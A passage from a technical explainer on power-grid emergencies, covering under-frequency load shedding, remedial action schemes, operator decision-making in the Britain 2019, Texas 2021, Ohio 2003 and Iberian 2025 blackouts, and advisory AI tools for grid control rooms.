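Consider a 50 Hz grid with 30 GVA of generators running and an H of 4 seconds. (A GVA, or gigavolt-ampere, is a unit of generator rating comparable to a gigawatt.) If the grid loses 1.5 GW of generation, then

rate of fall = 50 × 1.5 ÷ (2 × 4 × 30) = 0.31 Hz a second.

If nothing responds, frequency falls to 49.0 Hz in 3.2 seconds, or in 1.6 seconds with half the inertia. In practice, governors and batteries begin to respond within that time, and frequency normally levels off before customers lose supply.

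Load shedding begins when this response is too small. The under-frequency relays that carry it out do not measure the total shortage, so engineers divide customers into blocks with different frequency thresholds. As frequency falls, the relays disconnect one block after another until supply and demand balance. The UK's Energy Emergencies Executive Committee (E3C), a partnership of government, regulator and industry, lists these stages for England and Wales.

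| Stage | Frequency (Hz) | Share of demand shed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.80 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 48.75 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 48.70 | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 48.60 | 7.5% | 27.5% |
| 5 | 48.50 | 7.5% | 35% |
| 6 | 48.40 | 7.5% | 42.5% |
| 7 | 48.20 | 7.5% | 50% |
| 8 | 48.00 | 5% | 55% |
| 9 | 47.80 | 5% | 60% |

Until 2007 the lowest British stage was at 47.0 Hz. A technical panel raised this setting because it feared that the last blocks would disconnect too late in an extreme event. If the example grid lost 6 GW, frequency would fall by 1.25 Hz a second and take 1.4 seconds to go from 48.8 to 47.0 Hz, but only 0.8 seconds to reach 47.8 Hz.

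Placing the stages closer together makes it easier to shed too much load. Suppose the example grid serves 24 GW of demand, so that a 5% block is 1.2 GW, and that a relay and its breakers take 0.2 seconds to act. After the loss of 1.5 GW, frequency passes 48.80 Hz at 3.84 seconds and 48.75 Hz at 4.00 seconds. The first block disconnects at 4.04 seconds, after frequency has passed the second threshold. The grid is still 0.3 GW short, so frequency stays below 48.75 Hz and the second block disconnects at 4.20 seconds. The relays have then shed 2.4 GW to cover a shortage of 1.5 GW.

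Frequency then rises. Governors can absorb a moderate surplus by reducing generation, but a large surplus may trip generators on high frequency and create a new shortage. In the Wyoming event, surplus generation drove the frequency at one power station on the 60 Hz grid to 62.76 Hz, and the station's units tripped.

Where customers have many solar panels, disconnecting a feeder to shed load removes generation too. Shedding also reduces the load on the lines, which raises voltage, and Bialek notes that this made matters worse in Spain in 2025.

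### Britain, 9 August 2019

The lightning strike near Wymondley led to Britain's first automatic load shedding in eleven years (MacIver, 2021, *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system*). The relays cleared the fault correctly, but two large generators and many small ones stopped supplying power almost at once, and the grid held only enough fast reserves to cover a loss of 1,000 MW. The table gives the sequence of events from National Grid ESO's report.

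| Time after the strike | Event | Generation lost (MW) | Running total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 second | Small generators trip on the voltage disturbance | 150 | 150 |
| | Hornsea offshore wind farm cuts its output | 737 | 887 |
| | Steam turbine at the Little Barford gas-fired station trips | 244 | 1,131 |
| | Small generators trip because frequency is falling quickly | 350 | 1,481 |
| 25 seconds | Reserves stop the fall at 49.1 Hz | | |
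| 45 seconds | Frequency recovers to 49.2 Hz | | |
| 58 seconds | A gas turbine at Little Barford trips | 210 | 1,691 |
| 76 seconds | Frequency passes 48.8 Hz and load shedding starts | | |
| 85 seconds | Staff shut down Little Barford's other gas turbine | 187 | 1,878 |
| 4 minutes 42 seconds | Frequency returns to 50 Hz | | |
| 45 minutes | The last customers have power again | | |

The list leaves out some smaller losses. For example, more small generators tripped at 49 Hz, with an unexpected net effect of about 200 MW.

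Hornsea's turbines reacted wrongly to the voltage disturbance and set off a growing oscillation, and most of them shut themselves down. The manufacturer had already written a software update that fixed the problem, and installed it the next day. At Little Barford, readings from three speed sensors on the steam turbine differed by more than the control system allowed, so the system shut the turbine down. Steam pressure then built up and forced the two gas turbines offline. Investigators did not find out why the readings had differed.

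Load shedding disconnected about 1.15 million customers in Britain on 9 August 2019. *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), by the energy regulator Ofgem, puts the demand shed at 892 MW, or about 4%, while National Grid ESO counted 931 MW. Both figures are below the 5% planned for the first stage. Ofgem found that some relays did not operate because frequency stopped falling just above their trip point, within the tolerance the rules allow. Demand on the transmission grid fell by only about 350 MW, apparently because some 550 MW of small generators disconnected at the same time.

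Even this relief was enough to stop the fall in frequency, and the swing equation helps to explain why. A loss of 1,131 MW had made frequency fall faster than 0.125 Hz a second, so the rotors stored at most about 226 GW-seconds of energy. In the last 18 seconds before shedding, frequency fell by only 0.4 Hz, which corresponds to an average shortage of about 0.2 GW, less than the relief. In a faster collapse, the missing relief could have triggered further stages of shedding.

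Suppliers of fast reserves that had to respond within 10 seconds also delivered 17% less than they should have, and those that had 30 seconds delivered 14% less. Ofgem did not think that full delivery would have prevented the load shedding. The shedding also disconnected some sites that were supplying reserves.

Customers' own protection caused some of the longest disruption. Equipment on 29 commuter trains shut down when frequency fell below 49 Hz, and 22 of the trains needed a technician to restart them. An oil refinery shut itself down safely but took several weeks to return to full operation.

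Ofgem also found that the grid had been vulnerable to a more ordinary failure. A fault on a double line near the Saltend power stations would have disconnected 969 MW of large generators and tripped small ones, for a total loss of at least 1,600 MW. The system operator did not think that its standards always required it to allow for losses of small generators, and it weighed the cost of doing so against the risk. After the event, E3C called for a review of the reserves and the shedding scheme, and WSP, Cornwall Insight and Complete Strategy studied alternative designs for the scheme.

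### A remedial action scheme at Jim Bridger

A remedial action scheme can respond to the triggering event itself, before frequency or voltage has moved far, whereas load shedding begins after frequency has fallen. Jim Bridger, the Wyoming coal plant in the clearing-time study, has used such schemes since the 1970s. According to *PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS* (Miller, Schloss and colleagues, 2009), the plant has four 530 MW units and sends most of its power west over three 345-kilovolt lines. If one of the lines fails under heavy load, the plant must cut its output almost immediately or lose stability. Without a working scheme, operators must hold the plant to 1,300 MW at all times. The scheme lets the owners use over 800 MW of capacity that would otherwise need more lines.

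Engineers do most of the calculation offline. They simulate many combinations of faults, power flows and lines already out of service, and work out how much generation the plant would have to drop in each case. They store the results as coefficients in four lookup tables, one for each season.

While the grid runs, the controllers measure flows and check which lines are open. Every 200 milliseconds they use the tables to calculate up to 64 arming levels. Each is roughly the westward flow above which a particular fault would require the scheme to disconnect generation. For each fault, the controllers then calculate

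generation to shed = K × (westward flow − arming level) − generation shed in the last five seconds,

where K is a stored coefficient that usually equals one. Suppose the flow is 2,400 MW and the arming level for a certain fault is 1,900 MW. The scheme is then armed to shed 500 MW if that fault occurs. If the result is zero or less, it takes no action. Subtracting the recent shedding keeps the scheme from counting the same surplus twice when two faults come close together.

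The controllers also select in advance which generators to disconnect. For small amounts they select wind farms first, and for larger amounts they select a coal unit, or a combination of units and wind farms, that covers the need. They may trip at most two of the four coal units in one scan. The wind farms are farther away and have less effect, so the scheme has to trip about 130 MW of wind to match the effect of tripping 100 MW at Jim Bridger. Operators can override the choice of coal units beforehand.

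When a fault occurs, the scheme only has to recognise it and send the stored trip signals. Shah and colleagues found that the coal units had to disconnect within 5 cycles (0.083 seconds) of the start of the most serious faults, and the wind farms within 8 cycles (0.133 seconds), which is too little time for a person to read an alarm.

The scheme consists of two complete systems with three controllers each, so a broken controller should neither block a necessary trip nor cause a false one. Before adding the wind farms in 2021, engineers ran 130 test cases on a simulator connected to real controllers and compared the results with the correct responses, which planners had already written down. They found some situations where the logic needed changing. They then upgraded one system while the other protected the plant, and watched the upgraded system's decisions for a while before giving it control.

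The seasonal tables are a weakness because conditions on a given day may differ from those engineers simulated. *Adaptive RAS/SPS System Setting for Improving Grid Reliability and Asset Utilization*, a study by the US national laboratory PNNL, used the Jim Bridger scheme to test a way of recalculating the coefficients from near-real-time conditions. This would fit the response better to the day's conditions, but engineers would have less time to check the settings before the scheme used them.

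### A scheme that was not armed

The Wyoming blackout of November 2025 began with a different PacifiCorp scheme, at the Aeolus substation. The scheme was supposed to disconnect wind farms if either of two 500-kilovolt lines went out of service. PacifiCorp planned to open one line for maintenance and did not want this to trigger the scheme. The company followed its operating manual and raised the arming threshold above the actual flow, which in effect switched the scheme off.

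PacifiCorp then had to make sure that the grid could operate without the scheme. Its software simulated the loss of the line and calculated a voltage of 450 kilovolts at Aeolus, low enough to count as a violation. But nobody had enabled the low-voltage alarm for that substation since it entered service in 2020, so staff saw no warning. The true voltage would be far lower. In the software's model, 43% of the generators had missing or faulty limits on reactive power and could supply more of it than the real machines could.

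Two other organisations were monitoring the region. RC West, which oversees PacifiCorp's part of the grid, had low-voltage results on its screens, but its staff had little confidence in them. Its software had failed to solve about 64 cases in the area over the previous two months, and later studies had found no real problem. The only sign that the scheme was off was a small box that changed from solid to empty, with no alarm. The neighbouring coordinator, SPP, used a model in which the scheme was armed.

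PacifiCorp opened the line at 12:43. Part of Wyoming and South Dakota separated from the rest of the grid 0.62 seconds later, and the separated area collapsed within 6 seconds. About 250,000 customers lost power, some for 9.5 hours. WECC and NERC concluded that nobody could have intervened by hand once the collapse began. People could still have prevented it in the hours before by reducing wind generation or postponing the work.

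### The North American rules

For years the United States had no enforceable standard for reviewing these schemes. Henneberg and Erwin explain in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes* that the federal energy regulator rejected some of the early rules as "fill in the blank" standards that gave responsibilities to the wrong bodies. The regulator approved a replacement, PRC-012-2, in 2017.

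NERC's standard *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) requires the owner of a new or functionally modified scheme to submit the design to the regional reliability coordinator, which oversees a wide area and has no stake in the scheme. The coordinator normally has four months to review the scheme's logic, timing and arming conditions, and the effects of mistakes. The owner must resolve every problem the coordinator finds before putting the scheme into service.

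If a single faulty component makes a remedial scheme act when it shouldn't, the standard requires that the grid remain stable, without a cascade, and that voltages and equipment loadings stay within limits. A single failed component must also not stop the scheme from working when needed. Schemes are exempt from both requirements if neither acting wrongly nor failing to act could contribute to a cascade or a loss of stability.

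Planners must re-evaluate each remedial scheme at least every five years, including how it interacts with other schemes and relays. Owners must test it at least every six years, or every twelve if its possible impact is limited. After a scheme operates, or fails to operate when expected, the owner normally has 120 days to help determine whether the conditions justified the action, whether the scheme worked as designed, whether it solved the problem and whether it did any harm.

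The standard counts new logic as a modification that needs review. A change to the arming threshold doesn't count if it requires no other changes, and NERC gives the example of lowering a threshold from 500 to 450 MW. Reviewing every small adjustment would be slow and often add little. But a large enough change to the threshold can switch a scheme off, as it did at Aeolus, so operators need to know the current threshold as well as the approved design.

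### Why no one approves the action as it happens

Engineers and regulators accept these automatic actions mainly because they can examine the rules beforehand. A load-shedding relay compares one number with another, and a distance relay does the same after a division. The Jim Bridger scheme is much more complicated, but an engineer can still take a set of measurements, look up the coefficients and work out by hand which generators it would trip. If the answer is wrong, the engineer can find the line of logic or table entry that caused the error.

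This works only if people know the equipment's actual settings. In 2019 a wrong setting disconnected 22 MW of demand in southern Scotland at 48.8 Hz, although shedding there should not have started until 48.5 Hz. Ofgem also suspected that some small generators had manufacturers' settings that neither their owners nor the network companies knew about, so nobody could have included them in a study.

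Testing can show that a device follows its rule, but is less able to show whether the rule suits the grid. A technician can feed a relay an artificial frequency of 48.7 Hz and check that its breaker opens. The same test would not have revealed that shedding 892 MW would bring only 350 MW of relief. To find such a shortfall, engineers need to keep up-to-date measurements of what is connected and investigate each real operation.

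Coordination studies check the order in which devices act. A distance relay's delay has to be longer than the time a neighbouring relay takes to clear its own fault, and reserves should respond before customers lose power. British planners had coordinated the load-shedding stages with one another but not with the trains that shut down at 49 Hz, which fell under another industry's standards.

It also matters that the harm from a mistake is limited. Under the N-1 rule, the grid should survive if a relay trips a healthy line. If one load-shedding relay operates falsely, it affects only part of a block, and NERC's standard requires the grid to withstand any single malfunction in a major remedial scheme. These limits are designed for mistakes that happen one at a time. In Wyoming, relays tripped 14 lines in under a second because the same low voltage reached all the relays, and a study of a single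 false trip would not have covered that event.

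## What human operators decide in the minutes they have

In November 2025, part of the western US grid in Wyoming and South Dakota broke away from the rest and collapsed within seconds. People could have prevented this in the hours beforehand. In other emergencies, operators have several minutes, or even an hour, to give an order that would save the grid or plant, but they often use up most of that time before they recognise what is wrong.

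### From alarm to confirmation

*Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a report from a US national laboratory, describes the steps an operator in a transmission control room follows. The operator notices a measurement, often because of an alarm, and asks whether it is abnormal and why. The operator then asks what will happen if the condition persists, and software can help by simulating further equipment losses. Next, the operator looks for a procedure that fits, consults colleagues, issues an instruction and checks the grid to see whether it worked.

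Operators often give instructions by telephone to another company or a power station. The person who receives an instruction repeats it back, and the operator confirms or corrects it. This takes a few seconds but reduces the risk that someone opens the wrong circuit breaker. Checking afterwards that the equipment has responded can take minutes if it is slow.

Experienced operators usually take the first option that looks workable, which may not be the best one, instead of listing several and comparing them. Choi and colleagues point to the psychologist Gary Klein's model of recognition-primed decisions, which describes how experts such as firefighters decide under pressure. An expert recognises a situation as a familiar type, and a typical response comes to mind along with expectations about what should happen next. The expert imagines carrying out the response and acts if nothing seems likely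 to go wrong. Otherwise, the expert adjusts the response or thinks of another.

Acting on recognition takes much less time than full deliberation, but it relies on the expert having recognised the situation correctly. If later events don't match what the expert expected, the expert should assess the situation again, though people under stress are tempted to explain the mismatch away. An operator may work for many years without seeing a major grid emergency, so the necessary experience has to come largely from simulators.

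### Procedures for events and for symptoms

Written procedures can supply some of the experience a crew lacks. An event-based procedure deals with a particular event, such as a broken steam pipe or the loss of a named power line. Its steps can be precise, but the crew has to diagnose the event correctly before choosing the procedure. A symptom-based procedure starts from a measurement, such as a low water level or a falling frequency, and lists what to do whatever the cause.

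Nuclear plants widely adopted symptom-based procedures after the Three Mile Island accident, in which the operators misdiagnosed a leak. But a crew using them can spend a long time treating a symptom while its cause gets worse, and two symptoms may require opposite actions. Many plants therefore combine them with event-based procedures. The crew follows the procedure for the event it has diagnosed, while one person keeps checking a short list of essential functions, such as core cooling. If one of these is failing, the crew switches to the procedure for restoring it.

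ERCOT, the system operator for most of Texas, responds to power shortages using thresholds for reserves and frequency, which operators can apply without knowing why generators are failing. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the report of an official inquiry led by the US energy regulator FERC and the reliability body NERC, gives the thresholds. ERCOT declares a level 1 emergency when its fast reserves fall below 2,300 MW and it does not expect them to recover within 30 minutes. It declares level 2 when reserves fall below 1,750 MW or operators cannot keep frequency above 59.91 Hz. At level 3, when reserves fall below 1,430 MW, ERCOT can order load shedding.

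### Authority to disconnect customers

Grid operators have standing authority to order load shedding themselves, because asking an executive for permission could use up the few minutes in which shedding load would work. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that operators in Ohio had this authority in 2003 and, under NERC's policies, a responsibility to use it when the grid's security was at stake.

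The order is still hard to give because the operator must immediately harm customers to prevent a larger harm that might not happen. If the order succeeds, nobody sees the blackout it prevented. Numerical thresholds make the decision easier because the operator can point to the measurement that crossed the threshold.

### Texas, February 2021

On the night of 14 February 2021, extreme cold was shutting down generators across Texas while demand for heating was high. ERCOT declared a level 1 emergency at 12:15 a.m. and level 2 at 1:07, and called on customers who had agreed to reduce their demand. Generators kept failing. At 1:18 a unit producing only 133 MW tripped on a grid serving about 64,000 MW, and frequency dropped by 0.031 Hz because the other generators had little spare output. Two minutes later ERCOT declared level 3 and told local transmission companies to shed 1,000 MW.

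Frequency returned to 60 Hz by 1:26, but between 1:35 and 1:49 the grid lost more than 3,200 MW of generation. The table, based on FERC and NERC's chronology, shows how the operators responded.

| Time (a.m.) | Total load shedding ordered (MW) | Demand on the grid (MW) | Frequency (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | 1,000 | 64,256 | 59.944 |
| 1:45 | 2,000 | 62,690 | 59.820 |
| 1:50 | 5,000 | 61,469 | 59.496 |
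| 1:55 | 8,500 | 61,583 | 59.306 |
| 2:02 (last order at 2:00) | 10,500 | 58,197 | Just above 60 |
| 2:09 | 10,500 | 54,775 | 60.094 |

At 1:51 frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, which started a nine-minute timer on relays that protected about 17,000 MW of generation. If those generators had tripped, the whole ERCOT grid could have gone dark. Automatic load shedding does not begin until 59.3 Hz, so while frequency was between these two values, the grid depended on the operators' orders. Frequency reached a low of 59.304 Hz at 1:54, close enough to the load-shedding threshold that some relays tripped and disconnected about 276 MW. It rose above 59.4 Hz again after 4 minutes and 23 seconds, with just over half of the nine minutes left.

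The orders took several minutes to have their full effect. Before the 1:55 order, ERCOT had ordered 5,000 MW of cuts, but demand was only about 2,700 MW lower than at 1:20. This comparison is rough because demand also changes for other reasons, but FERC and NERC also note that the last 5,500 MW was still taking effect at 2:02. The operators had to decide how much more to shed while the frequency did not yet fully reflect their earlier orders. The timers might run out if they shed too little, and frequency could overshoot if they shed too much.

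They had time to do this only because the generators failed one after another. In the worst five minutes, frequency fell by about 0.06 Hz a minute, about 300 times slower than in the earlier example of a grid that suddenly loses 1.5 GW. FERC and NERC warn that losing one large unit while reserves were so low could have quickly pushed frequency below 59.3 Hz. Automatic load shedding would then have disconnected another 5% of demand, but the inquiry could not determine whether this would have saved the grid or made frequency overshoot and tripped more generators.

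The shortage lasted for days after the operators stabilised the grid, and load shedding peaked at 20,000 MW that evening. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died during the cold spell, most from causes connected to the outages.

Local companies struggled to rotate the cuts among customers because they had to spare hospitals and other critical sites and reserve at least 25% of demand for automatic load shedding. They eventually cut some of the reserved circuits too, which left less for the relays to shed if frequency fell again. The cuts also stopped some of the gas wells and processing plants that supplied power stations, since most of these were not on the lists of critical customers. An operator with five minutes left cannot find out which circuit feeds a gas plant, so someone has to list the plant months earlier.

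### Ohio, August 2003

On 14 August 2003, the operators at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, had an hour to prevent a blackout and spent most of it unaware that anything was wrong. Their alarm software had stalled at 14:14, but most of the control system still worked, so the screens gave no obvious sign that alarms had stopped arriving.

At 15:05 a 345-kilovolt line touched an overgrown tree and tripped, although it was carrying only 44% of its rated load. The grid no longer met the N-1 rule, and the operators had 30 minutes to correct this. The grid lost a second line to trees at 15:32 and a third at 15:41, and the power shifted to smaller lines, which began to overload and trip. The last important line from the south, Sammis–Star, tripped at 16:05:57. After that, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, stopping the cascade with the equipment in place would have been difficult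 or impossible.

FirstEnergy's operators had plenty of clues. The neighbouring utility AEP called at 14:32 about a line between the two companies that had tripped and reconnected, and called again at 15:19. FirstEnergy's operator answered that there was no problem because there had been no alarm. At about 15:35 a nuclear plant reported a voltage spike. The operators began to suspect trouble but thought it was on someone else's grid. They rarely passed the clues on to one another. They kept separate handwritten logs, and one of them worked across the hall.

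At 15:42, an operator finally told the computer staff that the displays didn't seem to be updating. The computer staff had known since 14:54 that two servers had failed, but had not told the control room. NERC notes that scores of routine alarms would normally have arrived during this period, so their absence was a clue.

Klein's model helps to explain these mistakes. The operators had assumed it was a normal afternoon, and they interpreted each new report on that assumption. AEP's operators did notice an overload, but they turned to a familiar remedy and asked for a 350 MW cut in power sales between regions. Such cuts usually take 30 to 60 minutes, and this one would have made little difference because most of the power on the line was going to local customers. Only heavy load shedding around Cleveland would have relieved the overload.

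In simulations by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, shedding 500 to 1,000 MW of load before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis–Star line from tripping later. By 16:05, it would have taken 1,500 MW. The blackout that followed cut off about 61,800 MW of load and affected some 50 million people.

FirstEnergy's operators began to understand their situation at about 15:45, when they still had 20 minutes. It isn't clear that they could have shed 1,500 MW in that time. The company could disconnect few customers by remote control, and its plan for rotating cuts required staff to travel to the equipment. The operators also had no simulator training for emergencies. Their written procedures for overloads and low voltage included load shedding, but they never used those procedures.

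ERCOT's operators had less time than those in Ohio, but their problem was easier to recognise. They could judge the state of the whole grid from frequency and reserves, and they had a specific action to take at each threshold. In Ohio, frequency gave no useful warning, and the operators had to work out from many separate measurements and reports that several lines were out of service.

### Too many alarms

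Operators more often get too many alarms than too few. In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than anyone can read them, usually because one fault disturbs many measurements at once.

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm upset several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. A control valve had shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid built up behind it. The operators tried to keep the unit running. Liquid overfilled a drum in the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and a pipe broke. The escaping hydrocarbons exploded about five hours after the storm first disturbed the plant. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

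*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, lists the excessive number of alarms among the reasons the operators responded less effectively. It also criticises the decision to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, and the screens, which gave no overview of the process. With an overview, the operators might have noticed that more liquid was entering part of the plant than leaving it.

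EEMUA's guide to alarm systems, which many plants use, suggests an average of no more than about one alarm per operator every ten minutes in normal running. After a major upset, an operator should be able to manage up to ten in the first ten minutes. Even if the two operators at Milford Haven divided the alarms equally, each faced about 12 times that rate.

Alarm floods can be even larger in grid control rooms. Choi and colleagues estimate that operators in Texas may have received more than 100,000 alarms a day during the 2021 storm, compared with about 1,000 on an average day. They based this on the number of components in the network, not on a count of actual alarms. Spread evenly over a day, 100,000 alarms would be about 70 a minute.

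Engineers can prevent much of this by removing alarms that require no action, grouping those with a common cause, and silencing those from equipment deliberately taken out of service. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, similarly concludes from Milford Haven that a plant should document the right response to each alarm and limit the total to what one operator can monitor. The main difficulty is that an alarm useless on most days may be the important one in an unusual fault.

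### AI assistants that only advise

Several developers are trying to reduce operators' workload by using large language models, which can answer questions in ordinary language. Operators still make the decisions and issue the orders.

EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, has demonstrated an alarm assistant called aLLarMa (EPRI, 2026). An operator can ask it, for example, to find all voltage alarms at a substation, or alarms that keep switching on and off. The assistant returns a diagram of the affected equipment, a table and a short explanation. A recent version also suggests basic actions. EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the language model to stop the model from inventing results.

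Choi and colleagues' laboratory, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies, has developed a broader system called eGridGPT. It is meant to choose and run the simulation programs that an operator would otherwise start by hand. It can also test a proposed remedy on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid that uses live measurements, before the operator sees it.

*Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a presentation by Kroposki from the same laboratory, also describes an alarm tool called SEA-IT. It groups related alarms and suggests an action that the operator accepts or rejects. For instance, it suggests restarting the data link if many measurements from one area disappear, or changing generators' output if frequency is falling. It can also warn that a level 1 emergency may be coming and retrieve the relevant NERC procedure. According to Kroposki, US security rules do not currently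 allow cloud services for this work, so the developers are designing their models to run on local computers.

Most of the evidence for these tools still comes from demonstrations. EPRI lists faster decisions and quicker sorting of alarms as benefits of aLLarMa but gives no measurements of either. Choi and colleagues expect generative AI to identify and locate faults faster and more accurately than operators can, and Kroposki ends by asking how to validate such systems. A good test would put crews through the same simulated emergencies with and without an assistant. It should measure how long they took to reach the right diagnosis and how often they accepted a wrong suggestion, since a confident but mistaken explanation could waste more time than it saved.

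### When advice arrives in time

Advice shortens the diagnosis and perhaps the decision, but the operator still has to give the order and wait for it to take effect. Suppose an operator working alone needs 10 minutes to diagnose a fault, 30 seconds to give an order and 3 minutes for the order to work, for a total of 13.5 minutes. With an assistant, the operator has a diagnosis after 20 seconds and spends 40 seconds checking it, so the total falls to 4.5 minutes.

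With between 4.5 and 13.5 minutes available, the operator in this example succeeds only with the assistant's help. With less time, even good advice comes too late, and the response has to be automatic. With more time, the operator would succeed without the assistant, although it could still catch a mistake or allow a smaller and cheaper correction. These limits depend heavily on how fast the order takes effect. If the operator could disconnect customers by remote control in 10 seconds, advice could help with as little as 1 minute and 40 seconds available.

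Advice would probably have helped little in Texas at 1:51 a.m., because the operators already knew they had to shed load and were waiting for their orders to take effect. An hour earlier, a good forecast of further generator failures might have persuaded them to start sooner. At Milford Haven, an assistant would have had about five hours to point out that the valve's indicated position did not fit the other measurements.

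Ohio is the strongest case for an assistant, because the operators had the time and the authority to act but did not recognise the problem. The assistant would have needed more than the alarms, though, because no new ones appeared after 14:14, and a summary of them might well have reported no new problems. FirstEnergy's control system went on sending accurate measurements to neighbouring companies all afternoon, so an assistant that read the positions of the circuit breakers directly could have reported the first lost line within a minute or so.

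## The Iberian blackout of April 2025: why manual and automatic responses both failed

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed and more than 50 million people lost power. Unlike the operators in Ohio in 2003, those in Spain knew something was wrong. They had spent half an hour reducing swings in power and voltage with measures agreed in advance with France. The measures worked, but they also raised the voltage. When high voltage began to disconnect power stations, the operators had less than half a minute before the collapse, and the automatic defences responded to frequency instead of voltage.

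ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, appointed an expert panel to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists 49 panel members, who were led by experts from the Austrian and Hungarian system operators, which the blackout had not affected. The panel's final report, published in March 2026, found no single root cause. ENTSO-E's presentation of the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes the event as Europe's first overvoltage blackout.

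### A grid with little voltage control

Spain relied mainly on conventional power stations to control voltage. Their regulators absorb more reactive power as the voltage rises, which pushes it back down. According to Bialek, only ten conventional plants were providing this dynamic voltage control that day, fewer than usual, and few of them were in the south, where much of the solar power was. A generating unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that Spain's system operator, Red Eléctrica, replaced it overnight but decided in the morning that it could do without a replacement for the rest of the day.

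Most wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means that their reactive power stayed in a set proportion to their output. A plant in this mode absorbs

Q = P × tan(arccos pf),

where P is its output in MW, Q is the reactive power in MVAr and pf is the power factor. At a power factor of 0.98, each 100 MW of output comes with about 20 MVAr of absorption. The plant doesn't respond to voltage at all. If its output falls, it absorbs less, even when the voltage is already too high.

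EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) calls this practice unusual, since almost all other grids with a lot of renewable power gave it up ten to twenty years ago. Iberdrola and Endesa, two utilities with a stake in the argument over blame, paid for the review.

The grid had shown warning signs before the blackout on 28 April. In pv magazine's *An uncomfortable truth*, the consultant Daniel Serrano lists abnormal voltage swings on 31 January, 22 April and 24 April. On the day of the blackout, the voltage began to vary noticeably at 10:30. Between 11:04 and 11:09 it rose by about 30 kilovolts (kV) at some substations, and transformers that supply the railway tripped at two sites near Zaragoza. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) describes this as a possible prelude to what happened later.

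### The oscillations and the agreed protocol

At 12:03, power flows and voltages in Spain started to swing about 0.63 times a second. The swings lasted almost five minutes and moved the voltage by up to 30 kV. The panel traced them to power electronics in southern Spain, and Red Eléctrica suspects the controls of one solar plant in the province of Badajoz. A slower oscillation, at about 0.2 times a second, began at 12:19 and lasted three minutes. It followed a well-known pattern in which the Iberian peninsula swings against eastern Europe.

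Swings like these can grow until generators fall out of step, so operators try to damp them quickly. Red Eléctrica and the French system operator, RTE, had agreed on a protocol for this. Operators reconnected 400 kV lines, ten of them by Bialek's count, to strengthen the connections between regions. They reduced exports to France in stages by 1,300 MW and exports to Portugal by 545 MW, because heavily loaded links make swings harder to damp. The direct-current link to France normally adjusts its flow to conditions at both ends, but operators switched it to a constant export of 1,000 MW.

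Reconnecting lines and cutting exports raised the voltage because more lines were in service and each carried less power. Spanish operators often disconnect lines to lower the voltage. To cut exports, Red Eléctrica selected the cheapest offers to reduce generation, which came mostly from solar plants in the south. As these plants cut their output, they also absorbed less reactive power, which raised the voltage further. If plants at a power factor of 0.98 had made the whole 1,845 MW reduction, they would have absorbed about 375 MVAr less.

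The oscillations had lowered the average voltage, so operators disconnected shunt reactors, the large coils that absorb reactive power. In one ten-minute period, according to EPRI, they disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed the voltage settings of the direct-current link. By 12:22 the oscillations had died down and the voltage was rising, so the operators began reconnecting reactors.

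EPRI questions whether the protocol suited the first oscillation. Reducing flows helps with a natural oscillation, but an oscillation driven by a faulty device can continue until somebody finds the device. Red Eléctrica concluded only afterwards that the first oscillation was driven in this way, and EPRI does not consider the matter settled. If the operators had been able to tell the two kinds apart quickly, they might have avoided some of the measures that raised the voltage.

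### The last 84 seconds

At 12:32:00, voltages across Spain began to rise. Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, a reduction Red Eléctrica attributes to their schedules. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* adds that smaller wind and solar plants lost another 208 MW and that some rooftop panels tripped. The table gives the panel's chronology, with some measurements from Red Eléctrica.

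| Time | Event | Voltage or frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 MW of wind and solar | 417.9 kV before the trip, about 424 kV after |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar disconnects at two substations in Badajoz | About 430 kV at one of them |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar disconnects in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres within about a second | Passing 435 kV in places |
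| 12:33:19 | The peninsula starts to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins | Frequency falling |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect | About 48.5 Hz |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops exporting, and the grid collapses | |

As Spanish plants disconnected, power from France replaced their output. 3.2 seconds after the first trip in Badajoz, the alternating-current lines were carrying about 4,600 MW into Spain. Spanish and Portuguese generators could no longer stay synchronized with those north of the Pyrenees, and relays separated the two grids. The separation protected France but left the peninsula without enough generation.

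Bialek says the whole collapse took less than a minute and a half, which is consistent with counting from 12:32:00, when small plants began to disconnect. Counted from the Granada trip, the collapse took only 27 seconds. Portugal lost no generation until after 12:33:18. Unlike Spain, Portugal required renewable plants to help control voltage, and Bialek concludes that the Spanish grid brought down the Portuguese one.

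### How an overvoltage cascade feeds itself

Relays in Spain disconnected power stations, whereas in the cascades of 2003 and in Wyoming they mostly disconnected lines. The failure in Spain spread through reactive power. When a relay measured too high a voltage and disconnected a plant that was absorbing reactive power, the grid lost that absorption along with the plant's output, so the voltage rose. Less power then flowed north, so the lines carrying it absorbed less reactive power, which raised the voltage further. The voltage at neighbouring plants then passed their relay settings, and they disconnected too.

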